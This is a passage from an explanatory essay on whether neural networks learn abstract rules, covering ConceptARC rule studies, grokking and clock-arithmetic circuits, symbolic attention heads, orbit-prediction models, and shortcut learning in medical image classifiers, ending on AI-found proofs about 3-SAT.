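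If the rule is written as a program, the system can run it on the demonstrations and throw it out if it doesn't reproduce them exactly. A correct program also works on a grid of any size. This is the kind of exact computation that Rocha and colleagues asked for, and it fits the exception that Chollet makes for systems that search for a solution. But the check cannot distinguish between two programs that both reproduce all the demonstrations. For example, "keep the middle cell" and "keep the middle cell, except in rows of seven" both pass if no demonstration has a row of seven. Which one the system submits depends on which the language model is more likely to write, and that tendency comes from its training.

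### Right answers from unintended rules

The official score counts finished grids and levels, regardless of the rule that produced them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also examined the rules. They gave three reasoning models the 480 tasks in ConceptARC, which cover 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same or different". For every task, the model had to state its rule in words and produce the answer grid. It received the puzzle either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as a picture. They compared the results with data from people, who saw pictures. The table shows the percentage of right answers at the first attempt, with the models at medium effort.

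| | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

The stated rules do not support either conclusion that these figures suggest: that o3 is slightly better than people at abstract reasoning when the tasks are given as text, and that it is nearly incapable of it when they are given as images.

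Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule captures the idea the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the demonstrations in another way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. For the ConceptARC puzzle about the middle cell, Claude gave an unintended rule, which was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule also gives the right answers for the small puzzle above, with blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3, yellow as 4, pink as 6 and orange as 7. In the first demonstration, 1, 2 and 3 occur once each, and the second smallest is 2, which is red. In the second demonstration only 7 occurs once, and in the test only 6 does. But if the row is orange, blue, green, the numbers are 7, 1 and 3, and the rule returns green, although the middle cell is blue.

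In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, used the colour numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test grid.

When the models worked from text and could use Python, about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19 per cent of Claude's. The figure for people was about 7 per cent. Accuracy on text therefore overstated the models' competence, because a good part of their score came from rules that would fail if someone renumbered the colours or moved the objects. People also described their rules more often in terms of objects and shapes, while the models more often used cells, rows and numbers.

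The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from these figures. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with right answers, and they had no rules for people's wrong answers. If every unclassifiable rule had been unintended, people would have relied on unintended rules about as often as o3. That is unlikely, but it shows how uncertain the comparison is. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they could not be misled by them. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that inference, whatever people would have done with numbers.

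An unintended rule may not be a defect. Nothing in the text indicates that the numbers are arbitrary labels, and a rule that uses them fits the evidence. The right rule depends on the people who set the task, as with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues. But someone who relies on a model to apply a rule to new cases wants the rule that people would expect, and a score on a few test grids is a poor guide to whether the model has learned it.

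When the tasks were shown as pictures, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python available, o3 stated the rule for 40.0 per cent of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. The figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini, and 14.4 and 6.9 per cent for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could use image-processing software. So a substantial part of the difficulty was in reading the picture and producing the grid, and less was in finding the rule. These results separate seeing from reasoning, which the attention scores of Sinha and colleagues could not do. But poor seeing also hinders reasoning, because a model that misreads the demonstrations has little chance of finding their rule.

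These findings depend on the models having used the rules they stated, which is generally hard to establish. The answer grid agreed with the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. Four people independently classified 192 of the rules and agreed with one another about 85 per cent of the time. When the models repeated a sample of tasks three times, their rules fell into the same group all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases, although the overall proportions hardly changed. The models date from 2025. Their successors have near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1, but those scores do not show which rules the successors use.

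### Ten tests for every rule

When a puzzle has only one test grid, a wrong rule has a fair chance of passing. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) reduced that chance in *ConceptARC at Scale* by giving each puzzle ten tests. They wrote a program that assembles puzzles from three parts: a layout of objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes the selected objects. For example, "recolour the objects inside the rectangle" and "recolour the objects above the line" differ only in the selector. They used the program to make 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with three demonstrations per puzzle, and reviewed them all by hand.

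They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the tests on average. It solved at least one of the ten tests in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

If the model had the same 63.5 per cent chance on every test, independently, it would get all ten right in about 1 per cent of puzzles. It did so in 23 per cent, so for some puzzles it evidently had a rule that worked throughout. In 70 per cent of puzzles it was right on some tests and wrong on others. It may have had a rule that covers only certain grids, or it may have had the right rule but sometimes made mistakes filling in the cells. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason for the mixed results, because the eight models between them solved all ten tests in 69 per cent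 of the puzzles.

The model scored highest on puzzles about the centre of a grid, at 83 per cent, but only 36 per cent on "same or different" and 33 per cent on counting. Sameness was still hard for a language model that reads grids as text, as it had been for convolutional networks. An unusual format may have lowered the counting score, since the answer was a set of coloured stripes laid over the original grid.

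Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 17.6 per cent of the tests. With 24, it solved 77.4 per cent, and it solved all ten tests in 58.3 per cent of the puzzles, which is better than any of the reasoning models. The comparison is unfair because those models had seen only three demonstrations, but it illustrates Chollet's argument well, since eight times as many examples made one of the weaker systems the best without any change in its design.

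These results don't carry over to the leading closed models. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size and family as the best one here, scored 42.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026, when the leaders scored above 90. But open weights allow researchers to examine a model's internal computations. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B had computed by the end of the third demonstration, when it had seen enough to infer the rule. They averaged these over eight different sets of demonstrations for each puzzle. Then they measured how often two puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, were closer together in the model's internal space than two puzzles with different actions. Chance would give 50 per cent.

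In the early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by layout (what the grids looked like). In later layers, they grouped mainly by action, and the figure for action reached 73.4 per cent. At that layer, the figure was 64.5 per cent for concept, 62.5 for layout and 57.7 for selector. Puzzles with the same action may look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only visually similar puzzles. The figure for action fell to 71.6 per cent. The same comparison gave about 60 per cent when it used a list of 132 visual features instead of the model's internal numbers.

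So the model's representation of "move" or "recolour" stays partly the same when the scene changes, which is part of what an abstract rule requires. The model represents much less clearly which objects to move or recolour, and in many of the puzzles, such as those on "inside and outside", the concept determines which objects to change. The 2025 models' mistakes with the top and bottom objects were similar. Gemini and o3 both had the right action, removal, but chose the objects by size instead of position. They are different models from the one examined here, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

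It is also uncertain whether Qwen uses this grouping when it answers, because Mondorf and colleagues only observed the grouping. They propose testing this directly by shifting the internal numbers for a "recolour" puzzle towards the cluster for "move" and seeing whether the model starts to move the objects.

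## Evidence from inside trained networks

Mondorf and colleagues propose testing Qwen by changing its internal numbers, which researchers have already done with other networks. A network's answers can match a rule by accident, but researchers can also examine the computation that produces them, change it, and check whether the answers change as the rule predicts.

Researchers mostly use two methods to study the inside of a trained network. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact about the input, such as an object's colour, from the numbers in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. The second is a causal intervention, which changes some of the network's numbers while it is running. Researchers may set them to zero (ablation) or replace them with the numbers from a run on another input (patching).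 If the input shows a red object, and patching in numbers from a run on a blue one makes the network answer as if the object were blue, the network uses those numbers to represent colour.

### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Addition modulo a number works like adding hours on a clock. Eight o'clock plus seven hours is three o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. Researchers usually use a prime number instead of 12.

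In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. In their main example, division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of the other half right. They called this late improvement grokking.

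Anyone who had stopped the training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. However, the delay does not always occur. With larger training sets, the two scores rose closer together. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training, greatly reduced the amount of data the network needed to generalise. For a more complicated formula, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tables.

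Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It turned the numbers into angles and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, the calculation for 8 + 7 goes as follows.

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7.

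2. It combines these using the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to 90 degrees, which is three o'clock.

3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

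With 113 numbers around the dial, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five dials, each with a hand that moves by a different amount when one is added. On the 12-hour clock, the hand of a second dial could move 150 degrees for each hour. The answer 3 would again score 1, but 2 and 4 would score −0.87. Over both dials, 3 would total 2, while its neighbours would total 0 and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, would total 1.

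Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. The network's weights and internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves, nearly all at the frequencies of the five dials. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, the error rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply. Keeping only those five lowered the error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making the network's answers worse.

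Once the researchers had identified the circuit, they could track its growth during training. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the data. The circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but the error on the test pairs stayed high, so test performance did not reveal that the network was developing a general method. The error fell sharply only in the next few thousand passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

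This is the best evidence in the field that ordinary training can produce a rule instead of memorized examples. But the network has symbols for only 113 numbers, so nobody can test the rule on larger numbers the way Barman and colleagues did with ordinary addition.

Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and others named this method the "clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza", or several methods in parallel. Researchers who have worked out how one network solves the problem therefore can't assume that another works the same way, even if both score perfectly.

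Researchers can also overlook an orderly method if they use the wrong analysis. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the jumble came from an analysis suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition with logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can add the exponents 2 and 3 like hours on a clock.

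### How vision transformers represent sameness

Tartaglini and colleagues had inferred from test scores that CLIP's vision transformer compares objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues looked for that comparison inside the network. They trained networks on pictures of two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, to answer "same" only if the objects matched in both shape and colour. In a harder task, the networks saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs had the same relation. CLIP and another pretrained network, DINOv2, scored at least 97 per cent on both tasks. DINOv2 had learned from pictures without captions, so phrases such as "two of" in CLIP's captions can't be essential to success on these tasks.

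A transformer's attention heads copy information from one part of the input to another. In CLIP's first few layers, most heads moved information between patches of the same object. From around the sixth of the 12 layers, they mostly moved it between objects or to the background. In the harder task, attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs, the order in which a person might solve the problem. Lepori and colleagues call the early layers a perceptual stage and the later ones a relational stage.

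Attention patterns alone don't show what the network does with the information, so the researchers edited what the network had stored. In the perceptual stage, the network stores colour and shape separately. When two objects in a picture differed only in colour, the researchers could change the network's answer from "different" to "same" by replacing one object's stored colour with one from another picture and leaving its shape alone. By the fifth layer, changing the objects' stored colours or shapes no longer reliably changed the answer.

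They then tested how abstract the comparison was by writing in colours and shapes that no object in the pictures had. The network compared these well when each was the sum of two real values, and moderately well when each lay between two real values. It had little success with values drawn at random from the usual range, and none with completely random ones. So the network had not simply memorised the objects, but it had not learned a fully abstract rule either, because its comparison worked only on values fairly similar to those it normally receives. Its failure on completely random values may matter little in practice, because such values may not correspond to any possible picture.

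In the harder task, the network also represented sameness itself. Using a probe, the researchers found one direction in the network's internal space for "same" and another for "different". When they added the "different" direction to a pair of identical objects at the fifth layer, the network treated the pair as different. Adding the direction that matched a pair's actual relation had little effect. In deeper layers, the probe could still read the relation accurately but the same intervention no longer worked, which illustrates why a successful probe is weak evidence of what a network uses.

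Some networks never developed the two stages. Networks that started from random weights had almost no heads that focused on a single object, and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did not show the expected sequence in the harder task. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried to produce the stages by adding penalties during training. One penalty encouraged the network to store shape and colour separately, and the other encouraged it to attend first within objects and then between them. Each shape appeared in only two colours during training, which left new combinations for the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks that started from random weights.

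| Added in training | Two objects, familiar combinations | Two objects, new combinations | Two pairs, familiar combinations | Two pairs, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Attention in stages | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | | | 94.1 | 77.4 |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of CLIP's circuits by Kempf and colleagues, who observed the circuits but didn't alter them. Either penalty was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task required both. Even with both penalties, the network did much worse on new combinations, so having both stages didn't guarantee a fully general rule.

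### Symbols inside a language model

Marcus and others have long argued that abstract thought requires symbols, meaning placeholders that can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such placeholders in Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and one incomplete example, all made of random words, such as "cat dog cat", "pen sky pen" and "ice map". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word should be "ice". If the pattern were ABB, it should be "map". The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

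They found three kinds of attention head, which work one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act on the last word of each finished example. They find the earlier word that matches it and pass on that word's position in the example, with little information about the word itself. In effect, they label the second "cat" as an A.

2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the labels from the finished examples to predict the next label, which is again A.

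3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, find the word that fills the place of A in the unfinished example, which is "ice".

To test the first two kinds of head, Yang and colleagues paired prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but "cat" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Patching the output of these heads from the second prompt into the first pushed the model towards "map", as expected if the heads carry the role and not the word. The heads also attended to the expected words. When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no comparable effect until almost all of them were off.

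The placeholders are not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contains traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task is also very simple, with only two rules, both about which word repeats. Finding this mechanism doesn't show that Llama uses it to solve an ARC puzzle or a problem in a novel setting.

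Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained smaller transformers from scratch on a similar task. These also developed symbol abstraction heads, but a different mechanism replaced the other two kinds of head. It moved the right word into the part of the internal space from which the network produces its answer. To measure how far a network relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb swapped the internal representation of A for that of B. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer then changed to the one the other rule would give.

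The flip rate rose sharply with the variety of the training data, from near zero with 200 training examples to 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5 per cent when the training data contained two rules and 95 per cent with ten. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned a non-symbolic method that worked on new examples, and switched to the symbolic one only after much more training, which somewhat resembles grokking.

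The most useful comparison for judging test scores used training sets in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could take a shortcut by learning each word's role and ignoring the pattern. These networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test examples, but their flip rate was near zero. When the test reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

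The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that had seemed important for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. They found the same signs of symbolic processing even in a plain network without attention. This counts against the view that a network needs built-in mechanisms for symbols. But they trained their networks on one artificial task, so it is still a guess that variety also produced the heads in Llama.

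### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* about a transformer trained on planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets' positions around their suns and trained the network to predict each next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions, even for solar systems outside its training data.

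Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had found this law, it should need only a little further training to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, then used a program that searches for formulas to fit the network's predictions for five random samples of solar systems. The program found a different law for each sample. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass, and not on distance. When they repeated this with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

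This test examines how a network adapts to a new task, on the assumption that a network that has learned a law should use it when examples are few. Vafa and colleagues prefer this test to probes, which read the network's internal numbers, because several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same numbers, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. They found something similar with the board game Othello. A network trained further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves but lost some other details of the board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one.

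*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the orbit result to the training set-up. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a probe could recover the coordinates only roughly from the network's representations of the symbols. A network that cannot represent distance accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

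They trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the network received. When it received 100, probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it received only the last two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions had learned something like Johannes Kepler's seventeenth-century description, in which planets follow ellipses. The network given two had learned something closer to Newton's, in which a force changes the planet's motion from moment to moment.

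Kepler's description holds for any lone planet around any sun, and Liu and colleagues found that it gave better predictions than the Newtonian one because it was less sensitive to noise. Training on orbits therefore did not favor the Newtonian description. The difference would matter if a second large body disturbed the orbit, because the path would no longer be an ellipse, while Newton's law would still apply.

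The reply is only partial evidence that networks discover the underlying law by themselves. The researchers obtained the Newtonian version by limiting the network to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. Their evidence also comes from probes, which are open to Vafa's objection. All their simulated suns had the same gravitational pull, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

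### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network with perfect outputs can still be badly organised inside. (This is not the group that ran the tile game.) They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting each neuron's activity at every pixel also produces a picture, which makes the entire computation visible.

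The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked over many generations. The second has the same design, but the researchers started it with random weights and used ordinary training to make it copy that skull. The two skulls look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing certain single weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

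Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation, because the network computes one idea, such as the shape of half a face, separately in several places (fractured) and lets things that should be independent affect one another (entangled). They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it does most harm where training data are scarce. As evidence, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. They also cite Lindsey and others' finding that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by a rule of thumb about numbers near 40 and 50.

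The skulls prove that identical outputs can come from very different computations, but they are weaker evidence about large models. The trained network had to reproduce a single picture and saw every pixel of it, so it had no new cases to handle and gained nothing from representing symmetry. The networks that learned modular addition were also trained in the ordinary way, but with weight decay and thousands of sums that shared a structure, and they ended up with an orderly circuit. Li and Webb's networks became more symbolic as their data became more varied. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a great many skulls might come to represent symmetry, perhaps through something like grokking, though they think it might instead become more fractured. Their examples from language models rest on a few trials each, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 no longer makes GPT-3's counting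 mistake, though it could have improved in this way without being any better organised inside.

The apparent disorder might also come partly from how researchers look at the network, as it did with multiplication. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by viewing the trained network's activity along other axes and changing many weights at once in random directions. Even then, the Picbreeder skull varied in meaningful ways, unlike the trained network's skull.

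In November 2026 some of the same researchers published a method for making networks more orderly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress the internal numbers of the first, and reward the first for being easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular internal patterns. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with this method and weight decay grokked in about one-twelfth as many steps as one trained with weight decay alone, though the step count excludes the work of training the second network. The result supports the idea that orderly internals and generalisation go together, at least in arithmetic. Sheppard and colleagues leave the effect on large language models to future research.

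### How much of a large model researchers can read

The modular-addition network has about 226,000 weights, going by its published dimensions, and Nanda and colleagues report that analysing it took a lot of manual work. Llama3-70B has roughly 300,000 times as many weights, and Yang and colleagues explained how it completes three-word patterns. Outsiders can't repeat even that analysis on the leading closed models, because the companies don't release the weights.

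*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow set of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons. Researchers disagree about whether this will improve. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have given little insight into how AI systems behave. It notes that in March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been their main tool. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal numbers down into features that people might be able to name. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends the goal of understanding networks completely, arguing that researchers keep finding simpler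 circuits that match the network's behaviour more faithfully.

Researchers may be able to show that a frontier model uses a particular rule on a particular simple task. They cannot yet identify which rule produced an arbitrary answer, so a user deciding whether to trust that answer still has to rely mainly on the model's track record.

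## Evidence from systems in use: hospital image classifiers and open mathematical problems

Medical imaging and mathematics provide conflicting evidence about whether machine-learning systems learn abstract rules. Researchers have found image classifiers relying on ink marks, printed letters and the look of one hospital's X-rays instead of on signs of disease. In the autumn of 2026, however, large language models proved several famous mathematical conjectures. The models' training data could not have contained the proofs, because nobody had found them yet.

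Field evidence comes from real patients and real open problems rather than cases designed for an experiment, but it rarely includes a control group. If a classifier does worse at a second hospital, the X-ray machines, the patients and the doctors' habits usually all differ too. The evidence also depends on what people choose to report. A company has much more reason to publish its model's proofs than its failed attempts, and a classifier that relies on ink makes a more interesting paper than one with no faults.

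### X-rays that gave away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

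Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH X-ray would therefore get an AUC of 0.861 on the combined collection. When Zech and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital instead of the disease, the networks were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays.

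So far this shows only that the shortcut was available. To test whether it mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. With a tenfold difference, it scored higher at those hospitals but not in Indiana. Field evidence usually lacks such a controlled comparison, and this one is much stronger evidence that the shortcut was to blame than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. The Indiana score is also imprecise, because only about 40 of the pictures there showed pneumonia. Networks also did not always lose accuracy at new hospitals. Those trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large one but about as well in Indiana.

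The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of the same problem. Developers were in a hurry and often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent systems and found that they relied on these differences rather than on signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate at first, but their accuracy fell when they were tested on X-rays from new hospitals.

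DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at an outside hospital isn't enough to expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a classifier that recognises portable machines will do well at both.

Another approach is to check data for shortcuts before training a model on it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), researchers made "shortcut detectives", classifiers that respond to a single technical property such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can tell infected patients from others in a collection, a model trained on that collection could learn the same property as a shortcut. The detectives succeeded on COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. However, a negative result rules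 out only the properties that researchers thought to test.

Collecting more images may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025). It lists shortcuts, such as the patient's position or text on the image, among the main reasons a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically usable models. A classifier can also perform worse on other patients at the institution that supplied its training images. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two groups of patients from a single institution, 9,860 in one and 5,893 in the other. Its AUC was 0.76 on the group that supplied its training images and 0.67 on the other, whose X-rays extended almost a year later.

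Commercial products can do much better than this. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) describes a test of one on the X-rays of 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. The program flagged 95.4 per cent of the X-rays in which two radiologists saw signs of pneumonia, and cleared 66.0 per cent of the others. Its AUC was 0.923. The radiologists judged the same X-rays, so these figures measure how well the program agreed with them, not whether it was right about the patients' actual condition.

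When the program flagged a patient, it was right 80.2 per cent of the time. A user elsewhere can't rely on that figure, even if the program has learned to detect only disease, because the figure depends on how common pneumonia is. The results imply that about 59 per cent of the patients tested had signs of pneumonia. In a clinic where only 100 patients in 1,000 had them, the program would flag about 95 of those 100 and 306 of the other 900, so it would be right about only 24 per cent of the patients it flagged.

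The same study gives a reason to doubt the early COVID-19 classifiers. When radiologists tried to tell from the X-ray whether a patient's pneumonia was due to COVID-19, they recognised only 50.6 per cent of the cases and correctly cleared 73 per cent of the patients without the disease (their specificity). When a network is nearly perfect at a task that experts find this hard, its developers should check what else distinguishes the two sets of pictures, although the network may also detect things that radiologists miss.

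### Ink, watermarks and a clever horse

Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with a surgical pen. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a skin-cancer classifier on 107 harmless moles, with and without such marks. It classified 17 as melanoma without the marks and 58 with them, so its specificity fell from 84 to 46 per cent. When the researchers cropped out the ink, it made only three such mistakes. Because the moles stayed the same, the ink is the only plausible cause. The network had presumably trained on pictures in which marked moles were more often cancerous.

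Ink markings can still give away the answer after harmless moles are removed from the data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network trained to tell melanomas that had spread into deeper skin from those that had not. The researchers kept the pictures with ink because they thought it would matter less when every picture showed a melanoma. But they acknowledged that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker melanomas, in which case ink would still give away the answer.

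Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its master. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example from a standard collection of photographs, in which many of the horse pictures had a watermark. A classifier used the watermark and the rider to recognise horses. The watermark is plainly irrelevant, but a rider, like the grass under a cow, is something often found with the animal in real life.

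All these classifiers learned from labels, but networks trained without labels can also take shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) tested systems that learn what ordinary pictures look like and flag the unusual ones. Every type of model in the study was sometimes right for the wrong reason. Different types made different mistakes, so combining several of them reduced the problem.

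In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues report that the same effects are widespread in the unsupervised training behind foundation models, which are large networks that others adapt to their own tasks. A hospital might download one, keep its features and train only a small classifier on top. If those features respond strongly to printed text, the classifier can pick up the text as a cue, and so can the classifiers of every other hospital that starts from the same model. Careful labelling at one hospital doesn't remove a weakness in the downloaded features. Large-scale pretraining made networks better at judging sameness and recognising sketches, but it doesn't ensure that a network relies on the features a doctor would choose.

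### Proofs that nobody had found

3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods were known, but all of them still took exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that this was unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases.

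The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. A running time of 2^√n, for example, would fit this description, and for 10,000 variables it would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The method also counts all the settings that meet the conditions. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens of text, roughly a hundred novels' worth. According to Zhang Jing (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, a model at OpenAI separately found a refutation on the same day.

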